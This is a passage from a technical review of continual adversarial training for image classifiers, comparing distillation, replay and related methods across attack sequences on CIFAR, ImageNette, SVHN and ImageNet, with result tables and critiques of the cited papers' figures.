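This can't fully explain AIR's wins on FGSM and PGD, because two attacks with the same limit don't need different features. Another possible explanation is interference during joint training. *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?* (2022) argues that tasks can interfere with each other when a network learns them together, as they can when it learns them one after another.

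Joint training accuracy also depends on how the attacks are combined. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports a union accuracy of 58.4% on MNIST for one method of training on three attacks together, and at most 42.1% for simpler methods. Zhou and Hua don't say how they combined the attacks.

Joint training was also quite inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 44.86% when the other task was clean images, 42.56% when it was FGSM, and 36.45% with all five tasks. AIR's 36.82% in the five-task sequence therefore beat an unusually low upper bound. In the same sequence, plain adversarial training had 43.16% accuracy under FGSM after three further tasks, compared with 39.97% for joint training. Plain adversarial training has no protection against forgetting, so it shouldn't beat joint training on an old attack if joint training is a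 true upper bound.

An older result suggests that the bound was low for the three-task sequences as well. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, on PGD alone and with the same limit, beat Zhou and Hua's joint training on all three tasks:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, trained on PGD alone | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Joint training on all three tasks | 70.62% | 51.35% | 44.36% |
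| AIR, trained on clean, FGSM, then PGD | 75.75% | 53.51% | 43.12% |

The two papers may differ in details such as training length, but the comparison shows that AIR can outperform this joint training and still do worse than ordinary adversarial training.

Zhou and Hua suggest instead that AIR wins because earlier attacks serve as pre-training for later ones. They add that this helps more when the easier attack comes first, and AIR did win somewhat more often in that order, in 17 of 29 comparisons against 12 of 29 in the reverse order. Dai and colleagues also found that sequential training could beat joint training on CIFAR-10, but only on average accuracy, not on union accuracy. Joint training won on their other two datasets.

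Learning tasks together also has a benefit beyond preventing forgetting, so a continual method could retain everything it learned and still fall short of joint training. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes an MNIST test that combined the distinction taught in one task with the noisy images used in another. An ensemble of separately trained networks, which forgot nothing, did worse on this test than a jointly trained network. It isn't clear how much this matters for attack sequences, since every stage uses the same images and classes.

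### The order of the attacks

Plain adversarial training usually forgot more when the hard attack came first. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on PGD, then FGSM, then clean images ended with 21.87% accuracy under PGD, about half of joint training's 44.36%. In the opposite order, the network ended with 70.93% accuracy on clean images, its first task, slightly above joint training's 70.62%. On MNIST, final accuracy under PGD was 2.66% when PGD came first.

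Zhou and Hua suggest that the network overfits to easy attacks because they are so simple to learn. A more basic reason may be that PGD searches more thoroughly than FGSM, so training on PGD last also maintains most of the robustness needed against FGSM. Training on FGSM or clean images last does much less to maintain robustness against PGD.

AIR helps most with the attack orders that cause the most forgetting. When PGD came first in the three-task sequence, AIR raised final accuracy under PGD from 2.66% to 91.55% on MNIST and from 21.87% to 42.35% on CIFAR-10.

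The effect did not appear on CIFAR-100. Plain training on PGD and then FGSM ended with 20.89% accuracy under PGD, close to joint training's 21.45%. When FGSM came first, plain training ended with 24.08% accuracy under FGSM, 11 points below joint training. AIR had little forgetting of PGD to prevent and improved on plain training by only 2.5 points.

Plain training preserved a surprising amount of robustness when the second task was clean images. Accuracy under PGD was still 20.21% on CIFAR-100 and 15.19% on CIFAR-10, although nothing in that stage trained the model to resist attacks. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a robust network on clean images of new classes with almost no penalty, it kept only 0.61% robust accuracy. Their classes changed between stages, which makes the task harder. The length of the second stage could also matter, but Zhou and Hua don't state it.

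The order also affects tasks in the middle of a sequence. The patch attack was the third of five tasks in both directions. AIR's final accuracy on it was 68.28% when AutoAttack images and clean images followed, and 48.32% when FGSM and PGD did. (The AutoAttack images came from a separate network, which makes them much easier to resist.)

Feature extraction depends on the order more than any other method. When PGD came first on CIFAR-10, freezing the features and retraining the last layers worked very well:

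| Method, after PGD, FGSM and clean images | PGD | FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 21.87% | 36.80% | 84.59% |
| Feature extraction | 44.42% | 53.63% | 73.77% |
| AIR | 42.35% | 52.44% | 76.66% |
| Joint training | 44.36% | 51.35% | 70.62% |

Feature extraction, which used no distillation or substitute images, beat joint training on all three tasks and beat AIR on both attacks. In this attack order, AIR did better than feature extraction on MNIST and CIFAR-100, though by only about two points on CIFAR-100.

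When training starts with clean images, feature extraction fails because the frozen features aren't robust. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was below 5% on every task after the clean, FGSM, PGD sequence. Zhou and Hua infer that attacks disturb the early layers as well as the classifier, so retraining the last layers can't repair a network whose features are easy to attack. But features that resist a hard attack remain useful against easier ones.

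A defender who knows of a strong attack from the start should therefore train on it first and protect the features the model learns from it. Hard-first sequences suffer the most forgetting only if the defender lets those features change freely. The approach won't work if the hardest attack arrives later, and defenders can't control when attacks arrive.

### Weak and strong versions of PGD

Zhou and Hua also trained CIFAR-10 networks on two versions of PGD with limits of 8/255 and 80/255. They list the smaller limit for the strong attack and the larger for the weak one, presumably by mistake.

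| Training order | Tested on | Plain adversarial training | AIR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, then strong | Weak attack | 36.59% | 45.70% | 37.03% |
| Weak, then strong | Strong attack | 39.35% | 37.20% | 36.57% |
| Strong, then weak | Strong attack | 10.89% | 29.09% | 36.57% |
| Strong, then weak | Weak attack | 42.56% | 42.87% | 37.03% |

A limit of 80/255 is very large. A red value of 120 could become anything from 40 to 200. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan, 2022) treats even 16/255 as a large limit on CIFAR-10. At that limit, changes may be visible, and some would alter what a person sees in the image. An attacker with a limit of 80/255 could turn some CIFAR-10 images into images from a different class, since the closest such pair that Yang and colleagues found is 54/255 apart.

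The strong attack probably stayed well below that limit. Zhou and Hua report only one set of PGD settings for CIFAR-10, ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 20/255 from its starting value. They give no separate step size or number of steps for the strong attack. If the attack started from a random point within the limit, as many versions of PGD do, the total change could be larger, but most of it would be random noise.

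The strong attack may have been much weaker than labeled. Joint training lost less than half a point when the limit grew tenfold, and plain training scored higher on the strong attack than on the weak one when trained on the strong one last.

A network that is robust to every change of up to 80/255 is also robust to every change of up to 8/255, since the larger limit allows all the smaller changes. Zhou and Hua conclude that robustness to a large limit doesn't guarantee robustness to a small one, but a network can appear to show this only if training hasn't made it robust at the larger limit, or if the test attack doesn't find the worst changes.

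The experiment still shows that a network can forget one version of PGD while learning another. Plain training on the weak attack cut accuracy on the strong one to 10.89%. AIR raised this to 29.09%, still 7.5 points below joint training. But the actual size of the strong attack's perturbations is unknown, so the result provides little evidence about robustness to large perturbations.

### The assumptions behind the experiments

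Zhou and Hua assume that the attack's identity is known in both training and testing. AIR uses the same classifier for all attacks, so it doesn't seem to need this information at test time. During training, however, someone has to recognise that a new attack has appeared and generate labelled examples of it.

The sequences also attack images from the same dataset at every stage. This suits an organisation that has kept its training data and only needs to patch its model. Zhou and Hua justify storing nothing with a different case, in which someone adapts a pre-trained model without any right to its training data. That person would have to train on different images, and the experiments don't show how well AIR would work then.

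Most of the sequences have only two or three tasks, which Zhou and Hua describe as typical for continual learning, but errors from repeated distillation could accumulate over more updates. In sequences that began with PGD, AIR's final accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 42.35% after three tasks and 36.82% after five. Joint training's accuracy fell by more, from 44.36% to 36.45%, so AIR's decline may come from the greater variety of attacks as much as from repeated distillation.

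## Attack-sequence experiments with replay of earlier attacks

Zhou and Hua compared AIR with joint training but not with replay, so their results don't show whether rerunning the old attacks would have worked better. Dai and colleagues compared training with and without replay, but their memory-free method was ALR rather than distillation. ALR penalises an attack's effect on the logits. In some of their sequences, the network did about as well without replay for the first few attacks, but by the fourth attack, the regularised networks trained with replay were ahead in every sequence.

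### The attacks and the fine-tuning rules

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 and a 28-layer wide residual network. The network first trains for 100 epochs against an ℓ2 attack. Then StAdv, an ℓ∞ attack and Recolor arrive in turn, and the network fine-tunes for ten epochs after each arrival. The four attacks change images in different ways:

- **ℓ2** limits the overall length of the change to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker can change one value by half its range or all 3,072 values by about 2/255 each.
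- **StAdv** distorts the image spatially, by moving pixels slightly.
- **ℓ∞** has the usual limit of 8/255 per value, so the overall length can be more than three times the ℓ2 limit.
- **Recolor** shifts the image's colours.

Dai and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which attack to train on:

1. **No replay.** Every batch uses the newest attack.
2. **Sampled replay.** Each batch uses one known attack, drawn at random in proportion to its recent average loss. If the average loss is 0.6 under ℓ2 and 1.4 under StAdv, about 70% of batches use StAdv.
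3. **Worst-case replay.** The trainer runs every known attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss.

Both kinds of replay rerun the old attacks on the training images and store no adversarial examples. Dai and colleagues point out that a defender doesn't forget how an attack works and so can always rerun it.

Some runs also use ALR, both in the initial training and during fine-tuning, and apply it to whichever attack the current batch uses.

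Dai and colleagues used fairly demanding tests, with the full AutoAttack for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits and 20-step versions of StAdv and Recolor.

### Replay and no replay on CIFAR-10

The table gives union accuracy, in per cent, over the attacks that had arrived by each stage.

| Fine-tuning rule | ALR | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After Recolor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | No | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 |
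| Sampled replay | No | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 |
| Worst-case replay | No | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 |
| No replay | Yes | 55.04 | 36.66 | 19.20 |
| Sampled replay | Yes | 55.83 | 35.68 | 34.92 |

Without ALR, the network needed replay. When it trained on only the newest attack at each stage, it withstood all four attacks on just 2.49% of images by the end of the sequence.

With ALR, sampled replay was 0.8 points ahead of training without replay after the second attack and 1.0 behind after the third. Those differences are too small to separate the two rules, since Dai and colleagues give only one figure for each score. After the fourth attack, however, replay was 15.7 points ahead. Longer fine-tuning didn't help the network without replay. With 25 epochs per attack, its final union accuracy was 17.21%, compared with 36.83% with sampled replay.

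The table shows accuracy on each attack for networks that all used ALR. The last column covers all four attacks, including those not yet introduced.

| Stage and rule | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on ℓ2 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 31.27 |
| After StAdv, no replay | 62.22 | 61.50 | 21.40 | 70.87 | 21.14 |
| After StAdv, sampled replay | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 15.29 |
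| After ℓ∞, no replay | 69.15 | 47.33 | 42.08 | 68.62 | 36.62 |
| After ℓ∞, sampled replay | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.52 |
| After Recolor, no replay | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 |
| After Recolor, sampled replay | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 |

The two networks had tied in union accuracy after the third attack, even though the one trained without replay had forgotten a good deal. Its accuracy under StAdv fell by 14.2 points while it learned the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 3.6 points with replay. This drop hardly affected union accuracy, which can't exceed accuracy under the hardest attack. The hardest attack at that stage was ℓ∞, and the network without replay, which had just trained only on ℓ∞, was 5.5 points more accurate under it than the network with replay.

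Training on Recolor alone then cut accuracy under StAdv to 25.77%, less than half the figure with replay. StAdv became the hardest attack, so union accuracy could be no higher than 25.77%. Accuracy under ℓ∞ also fell, to 27.43%, so even if accuracy under StAdv had not dropped, union accuracy would still have been at least seven points lower than with replay.

The Recolor update raised accuracy under Recolor by only 0.6 points, because the network already resisted that attack fairly well, and it cut union accuracy over all four attacks from 36.62% to 19.20%. Skipping the update would have left union accuracy slightly above that of the network trained with replay. Even the initial network, trained only on ℓ2, had higher union accuracy than the network after three updates without replay.

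Testing the updated network against all the known attacks before releasing it would reveal the problem, but a defender who can test on the old attacks can usually train on them too. Dai and colleagues report each run's results from the epoch that did best on the known attacks, so even their runs without replay seem to have used the old attacks to decide when to stop.

### The effect of a regularised starting network

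After the second attack, ALR without replay scored 55.04% and ordinary replay scored 48.13%. Much of this gap may come from the initial training, which involved no earlier attacks to replay or forget, so it may not mean that a regulariser works better than replay. Before either network had trained on StAdv, the regularised one classified 48.23% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 2.08% for the ordinary one.

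The same problem affects comparisons with joint training. After two attacks and after three, ALR without replay had higher union accuracy than all three joint training recipes that Dai and colleagues tried, none of which used ALR.

To separate the two effects, Dai and colleagues ran further experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained ordinary networks on one attack and fine-tuned them on another, with and without ALR, for 144 pairings of twelve attacks. ALR improved union accuracy for most pairings, by as much as 8.66 points. It also usually helped when they used it only in the initial training. ALR therefore seems useful alongside replay at both stages, but all of these runs used sampled replay, so they don't show whether ALR can replace it.

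### Other datasets and attack orders

Dai and colleagues repeated the sequence on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and tried a second order on each dataset: ℓ∞, StAdv, Recolor, then ℓ2. The next table gives union accuracy for the networks with ALR. Each pair of figures shows accuracy without replay, then with sampled replay. The "Start" column gives the initial network's union accuracy over all four attacks.

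| Dataset, first attack | Start | After 2nd attack | After 3rd attack | After 4th attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 31.27 | 55.04 / 55.83 | 36.66 / 35.68 | 19.20 / 34.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 29.87 | 33.69 / 44.47 | 19.20 / 40.82 | 24.19 / 38.24 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 18.01 | 71.34 / 69.89 | 46.50 / 37.86 | 35.62 / 42.62 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 52.92 | 42.60 / 56.54 | 48.31 / 52.94 | 42.96 / 51.95 |
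| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 4.37 | 20.12 / 23.62 | 6.98 / 12.59 | 3.83 / 8.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8.62 | 3.77 / 18.75 | 3.91 / 17.60 | 7.99 / 15.96 |

Replay was ahead at the end of all six sequences, by 4 to 16 points. In five of the six, the network without replay finished with a lower union accuracy over the four attacks than it had before any updates (the "Start" column), although on CIFAR-100 the drop was under a point. The network with replay improved on its starting accuracy in five of the six.

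The network without replay kept up with the one using replay only when ℓ2 came first, and only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. This is partly because union accuracy at each stage counted only the attacks introduced so far. On CIFAR-10, training on StAdv alone always reduced robustness to the ℓ∞ attack. When ℓ∞ came first, accuracy under it fell from 51.49% to 35.67%, which lowered union accuracy. When ℓ2 came first, accuracy under ℓ∞ fell from 34.00% to 21.40%, but ℓ∞ didn't yet count toward union accuracy, and training on it in the next stage repaired the loss.

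Training without replay had its best result on ImageNette. After the third attack in the ℓ2-first order, the network trained this way was 8.6 points ahead of the one trained with sampled replay. It was better under the ℓ∞ attack and had not forgotten StAdv, with 71.80% accuracy compared with 69.22%. It lost its lead after the next attack, when its accuracy under StAdv fell to 49.35%.

The ImageNette results were also quite sensitive to fine-tuning length. In the ℓ∞-first order with ALR, the final gap between training with and without replay was 9.0 points after ten epochs per attack but 1.3 points after 25. Without ALR, ten epochs per attack gave 50.29% without replay and 50.55% with it. The initial ordinary network already had a union accuracy of 50.32% over the four attacks, so neither version had much left to learn.

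On CIFAR-100, ALR could make forgetting worse. When StAdv followed ℓ∞ without replay, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 28.01% to 3.81% with ALR and from 27.61% to 15.43% without ALR. This is possible because, without replay, ALR limited only how far StAdv could move the logits. Worst-case replay without ALR worked best among the fine-tuning methods, ending at 14.55% and 18.61% in the two attack orders, compared with 18.74% and 19.15% for the best joint training.

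None of these experiments tests distillation, because ALR doesn't use the old network's predictions. Penalizing the new network for departing from those predictions might have prevented some of the damage from Recolor. It is hard to say how much, because the defender would be comparing the two networks on recoloured images, and agreement on those might not extend to spatially distorted ones.

### Distillation and replay in the same experiment

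Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, compared distillation and replay more directly. Their method, SSEAT, uses both. A ResNet-18 trains first on clean images and then on one attack per stage. Each attack has 1,000 adversarial images, and the replay buffer holds another 1,000.

SSEAT chooses images for the buffer by how stable the network's predictions are. It makes several altered copies of each candidate, for example by changing the colours or covering part of the image, and counts how many copies get the most common prediction. If seven of ten copies get that prediction, the image's uncertainty is 0.3. SSEAT sorts the candidates by uncertainty and picks images at regular intervals along the sorted list, so the buffer contains both typical images and ones near a class boundary.

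At each stage, SSEAT chooses from the current buffer and the new adversarial images. These total 2,000, so it keeps every second one. The number of images from each earlier attack should therefore roughly halve at every later stage. An attack with 500 images in the buffer would have about 30 left after four more attacks.

The distillation penalty compares the old and new models on two different versions of the same image:

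$$L_{\text{con}} = JS\big(\hat f_{t-1}(A_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\Vert\,\hat f_t(A_2(x)+\delta_2)\big)$$

A₁ and A₂ are random alterations such as cropping, δ₁ and δ₂ are attacks on the altered images, and the hats mark probabilities computed from rescaled logits. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. In the full method, this penalty applies only to images from the buffer.

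An ablation on CIFAR-10 gives the comparison that matters here. The table averages accuracy over five attacks after the end of training.

| Version of SSEAT | Average under five attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 72.8% | 80.2% |
| Replay only | 74.7% | 82.0% |
| Both | 76.4% | 82.9% |

Replay beat distillation by about two points under each of the five attacks, and combining them beat either alone. This is only weak evidence for replay, because each score comes from 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The replay buffer is also generous, as large as the training set for a whole stage.

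The attack sequences caused little forgetting, so these experiments can't show a large difference between methods of preventing it. In one of the main CIFAR-10 tests, plain sequential training finished only 3 to 7 points behind SSEAT under each attack, though it was 21 points behind on clean images. All the attacks had the same ℓ∞ limit, so resistance to one probably carried over to the others.

Wang and colleagues ran all these tests in a black-box setting, where the attacker can't use the defended network's gradients. Raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered SSEAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 78.4% to 76.7%. At the higher limit, PGD computed directly on the network would almost certainly have lowered accuracy far more. When they increased the training data, accuracy rose to about 92% on attacked images but was only 78.8% on clean ones. Attacks should make images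 harder to classify, so the network had presumably learned to use traces left by the attacks. Replay's two-point advantage may not hold against an attacker with full access to the network.

### Comparisons on ImageNet

Dual-level Defense Routing (DDeR), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, stores no images and avoids forgetting mainly by giving each attack some parameters of its own. It keeps a large pre-trained vision transformer frozen and adds a shared set of small trainable modules, called experts. Each attack gets its own router, a single layer that decides how to combine the experts' outputs. The attack is unknown at test time, so a separate selection network chooses the router.

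The selection network has to learn to tell the attacks apart, although it never receives data from two attacks at once. DDeR therefore uses a form of feature replay, drawing artificial features from a stored mean and covariance for each earlier attack. When a new attack arrives, DDeR also averages the most active experts' new weights with their old ones, so that training doesn't completely overwrite the old weights.

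The baselines' results are more useful than DDeR's own for comparing distillation with replay. Wang and colleagues took five existing adversarial training methods, fine-tuned each on the attack sequence, and added distillation from the old model to reduce forgetting. They also ran SSEAT, with its replay buffer, on the same sequences and the same type of network. The table averages their published scores over the attacks in each sequence.

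| Attack sequence on ImageNet | PGD training with distillation | Best of the five with distillation | SSEAT | DDeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five different attacks | 39.8% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 68.6% |
| Seven different attacks | 46.1% | 52.5% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| Four versions of PGD, strongest first | 37.2% | 37.2% | 35.8% | 39.6% |

SSEAT was 4 to 5 points ahead of the best method that used distillation when the sequence contained different attacks. When the stages differed only in PGD's perturbation limit and number of steps, ordinary PGD training with distillation did slightly better than SSEAT without storing anything, roughly as the theory predicts for similar attacks.

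The evidence is only suggestive, because SSEAT differs from these methods in more than its buffer. The choice of training method alone made a large difference. All five competitors on the five-attack sequence used distillation, but the best scored 13.5 points higher than ordinary PGD training. A cleaner test would add a buffer to one of these methods.

Some of the figures for the five-attack sequence are also hard to believe. DDeR's accuracy was 70.34% on clean images, 68.49% under AutoAttack and 67.38% under PGD, although AutoAttack should have been the harder test. SSEAT shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues may have generated the test images in advance against another network. An attacker who knew DDeR's design could try to make the selection network choose the wrong router, and images generated in advance wouldn't test for this.

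They also trained the networks on a sequence of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and reported union accuracies of 38.21% for DDeR, 36.94% for SSEAT and 34.21% for the best method that used distillation alone. For all seven methods, the union accuracy exactly equals the accuracy under ℓ1, the hardest of the three attacks. This would require every image classified correctly under ℓ1 to also be classified correctly under the other two. It seems more likely that they reported the lowest of the three scores, in which case the true union accuracies would be somewhat lower.

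DDeR's ablation suggests that the stored feature statistics contributed less to its success than the separate routers and selection network. On the five-attack sequence, adding the routers and selection network raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points, depending on the attack, and adding the artificial features raised it by another 2 to 5 points. A defender could thus keep much of the earlier robustness by using different parameters for different attacks, an alternative to both distillation and replay.

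Neither Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments nor the SSEAT experiments include AIR. Wang and colleagues suggest that AIR's altered copies may fail when the attacks in a sequence are very different. AIR's results against joint training can't be compared directly with SSEAT's or DDeR's, because the networks, attacks and tests all differ.

### Learning from a few examples of each attack

Replay in the style of Dai and colleagues assumes that the defender has the code for each attack. A company that discovers an attack when someone uses it may have only a few captured images. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this situation, in which the defender receives a small, fixed number of labelled examples per class for each new attack.

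The method first trains a defence network on one attack, such as PGD, using as many examples as needed. It then freezes the feature extractor and updates only the classifier. Each new attack adds a new set of outputs, so a ten-class network has 20 outputs after the second attack and 30 after the third. With the outputs numbered from 0, an image of class 3 altered by the third attack has the label 23. Only the last digit counts at test time, so the network can still predict the right class when it confuses one attack with another.

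The defender preserves the earlier outputs by storing one feature vector for each class under each attack and mixing these vectors into later training. Ten classes and ten attacks require a hundred vectors and no images. Because the feature extractor never changes, the vectors don't go out of date as Honda's class averages do, but the network also can't learn new features. If training on the first attack didn't make the extractor robust to the way a later attack changes images, a new classifier may have few useful features to rely on.

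A few examples per class are easy to overfit, so the method prepares for later attacks during the initial training. It creates empty "virtual" classes and trains the network to keep the real classes compact, which leaves room between them. It also discards any new example that the network already classifies correctly. This kind of check would have helped in the Recolor stage of Dai and colleagues' sequence, where the network had little left to learn and training risked erasing much of what it had already learned.

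The original, undefended network still handles clean images, and a small third network decides how much weight to give each model's prediction. Wang and colleagues report that the system outperformed a wide range of baselines on CIFAR-10 and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They also found that its accuracy levelled off as the number of attacks grew, and suggest that a defence might eventually need few further updates. Dai and colleagues note that the attacks in this work all share an ℓ∞ limit and differ only in how they search for the most damaging change. Accuracy might not level off if the next attack used a spatial distortion or a colour shift. The attackers also know the original network's architecture and training data but not the defence, so the results don't show how well the defence would withstand an attack designed against it.

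## Experiments in which new classes arrive

The theory suggests that distilling on images of new classes will often fail to separate old classes from new ones, and that even a few stored images could help a lot. Cho and colleagues tested this most directly by training FLAIR and several other methods both with no stored images and with 2,000.

Besides the class sequences from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the experiments used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers split into five tasks of two digits each. The network was a ResNet-18, trained against PGD for 50 epochs per task on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100. After the last task, it was tested on clean images, under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

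### Plain distillation without stored images

The table gives results for some of the methods that stored nothing. Accuracies are in per cent, and robust backward transfer is in points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, robust backward transfer | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no protection | 18.98 | 16.27 | −72.36 | 4.73 | 6.45 |
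| R-LwF | 18.98 | 16.28 | −72.66 | 5.03 | 6.22 |
| I-AdaAD | 18.89 | 16.17 | −71.90 | 5.12 | 6.49 |
| R-LwF-MC | 40.24 | 14.77 | −34.05 | 6.54 | 3.20 |
| FLAIR | 43.64 | 17.02 | −22.09 | 8.59 | 15.96 |
| FLAIR+ | 44.22 | 20.46 | −24.66 | 10.20 | 27.21 |

Neither R-LwF, the simplest form of distillation, nor I-AdaAD, which also distills on attacked images, did better than adversarial training with no protection against forgetting.

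The scores in the first three rows mean that the networks can classify only images from the last task. The last two CIFAR-10 classes make up a fifth of the test images, so a network that predicts only those two classes can't score above 20%. Scores of 18.98% on clean images and 16.27% on attacked images correspond to classifying about 95% and 81% of the images in those two classes correctly, and none in the other eight. On CIFAR-100, with ten tasks, the limit is 10%.

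The form of the loss seems to be the main reason for this collapse. R-LwF-MC distills on the same clean images as R-LwF, but it uses separate binary cross-entropy losses for the old and new classes, as FLAIR does. This removes the conflict over the old logits and keeps them from all falling together. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than doubled, so images of new classes carry some information about the old ones.

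Robustness didn't recover with R-LwF-MC. On SVHN, it classified 58.02% of clean images correctly but only 3.20% under AutoAttack. Like R-LwF, it compares the old and new models only on clean images. FLAIR also compares their responses to attacks. It reached 15.96% under AutoAttack on SVHN, with clean accuracy only seven points higher than R-LwF-MC's.

On CIFAR-10, FLAIR's 17.02% is less than a point above training with no protection, but its correct answers are spread over more classes. It also learned each new task less well. Its final accuracy under PGD was 18.42%, so its average on the first four tasks was at most 23%. Adding back the 22 points it forgot gives an average of at most 45% just after it learned each task. The same calculation gives at least 72% for the unprotected network. Some of FLAIR's low forgetting therefore comes from having learned less in the first place, as one would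 expect from a loss that never pushes a new class above an old one.

Methods without a buffer may fail on harder datasets. Cho and colleagues also split Tiny-ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes, but they report only results with 2,000 stored images because performance without them was much lower. Even with the buffer, FLAIR+ reached only 7.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the next-best method reached 3.58%.

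### What stored images add to the same method

The cleanest way to test whether stored images help is to add them to a method that works without them. The buffer in these experiments has a fixed size, so each class's share shrinks as classes accumulate. A buffer of 2,000 images holds 250 for each of the eight old classes during the last CIFAR-10 task, but only about 22 for each of the 90 old classes during the last CIFAR-100 task. The next table shows FLAIR+'s results with different numbers of stored images.

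| Dataset | Measure | None stored | 500 stored | 2,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 44.22% | 50.80% | 61.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy | 20.46% | 24.74% | 30.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust backward transfer | −24.66 | −19.85 | −12.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 29.47% | 35.26% | 38.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack accuracy | 10.20% | 12.52% | 14.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust backward transfer | −14.26 | −12.33 | −8.43 |
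| SVHN | Clean accuracy | 66.26% | 74.46% | 83.83% |
| SVHN | AutoAttack accuracy | 27.21% | 35.13% | 40.10% |
| SVHN | Robust backward transfer | −17.53 | −8.51 | −2.74 |

Storing 2,000 images raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4 to 13 points, or 40% to 50% more correct answers on each dataset. Chance can't explain a difference that large, because the AutoAttack scores for FLAIR+ stayed between 20.28% and 20.70% when Cho and colleagues repeated the memory-free CIFAR-10 experiment four times.

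A buffer of 500 images gave FLAIR+ about half the benefit of a buffer of 2,000. By the last task on CIFAR-100, the smaller buffer holds only five or six images for each old class.

Stored images probably help so much because they give FLAIR examples from outside the new classes. Without a buffer, FLAIR computes its loss for the new classes only on images of those classes, so nothing teaches the network to keep its ship output low on a photograph of a cat. A stored photograph of a cat has a target of zero for every new class, so training on it pushes the ship output down.

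In these results, distillation alone doesn't match distillation combined with replay. We can't tell how it compares with replay alone, because the version with a buffer still uses the old model.

### Distillation alone and replay alone

Cho and colleagues also trained 13 other methods with 2,000 stored images, so memory-free FLAIR+ can be compared with methods that use replay. The comparison needs some care because FLAIR+ trains on more strongly augmented images than the other methods in the main tables. An appendix gives the other methods' results with the stronger augmentation. All figures in this table are accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent.

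| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR+, no stored images | 20.46 | 10.20 | 27.21 |
| Best of the 13 with a buffer | 27.10 | 8.68 | 26.68 |
| Best of the 13 with a buffer and stronger augmentation | 29.81 | 13.61 | 33.16 |
| PGD training on new and stored images, stronger augmentation | 27.54 | 8.74 | 25.30 |

In the main tables, memory-free FLAIR+ beats all 13 methods on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, though by only half a point on SVHN. But it loses to ten of them on CIFAR-10.

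Part of that success comes from the augmentation. When the other methods use it too, two of them outperform memory-free FLAIR+ on CIFAR-100 and five do on SVHN. When no method uses it, memory-free FLAIR reaches 8.59% on CIFAR-100, just behind the best method with a buffer, and on SVHN it does worse than seven of the 13.

The last row of the table is the closest to a test of replay alone, because that network trains on the new and stored images together without using the old model. With the same augmentation, distillation alone did better than this network on CIFAR-100 and SVHN but seven points worse on CIFAR-10. The 2,000 stored images are spread over fewer classes and tasks in CIFAR-10 than in CIFAR-100, which may help replay there, but SVHN has the same number of both as CIFAR-10, so this can't be the whole explanation.

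Nearly all the methods that overtook memory-free FLAIR+ on CIFAR-100 and SVHN combine replay with distillation. One is R-iCaRL, an adversarially trained version of the replay method iCaRL. It uses almost the same loss as R-LwF-MC but adds stored images. With the stronger augmentation, it reached 13.61% on CIFAR-100 and 32.12% on SVHN.

A defender choosing between existing methods may therefore be better off with a good memory-free method than with simple replay, especially when there are many classes. But the memory-free method's better results would be only weak evidence about the value of stored images, because the methods also differ in many other ways. A defender who already uses FLAIR+ and is allowed to store some images should do so.

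### Why small buffers work poorly

In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (ICCV 2025), Mi, Tang and colleagues combined adversarial training with several replay methods and found that small buffers did little for robustness. On CIFAR-10, plain sequential training ended with 15.65% accuracy under PGD. Storing 200 images raised this to 17.86%, and storing 5,120, about a tenth of the training set, raised it to 27.28%. Joint training reached 50.93%.

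Mi and colleagues identified two problems. The first is that adversarial training speeds up forgetting, through the same push on old-class scores that Cho and colleagues described. The second, which Mi and colleagues call gradient obfuscation, arises when few images are stored. The network overfits to those images, and the attacks it computes during training point in different directions from those of a jointly trained network. They found that the two networks' gradients were more closely aligned when the buffer was larger.

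Gradient obfuscation usually means masked gradients, which make a network look more robust than it is. There is little sign of that here, since AutoAttack accuracy was within a point of PGD accuracy for ordinary replay on CIFAR-10 with either buffer. The finding is more useful as a warning that the adversarial examples of old classes that a buffer provides for training may be poor.

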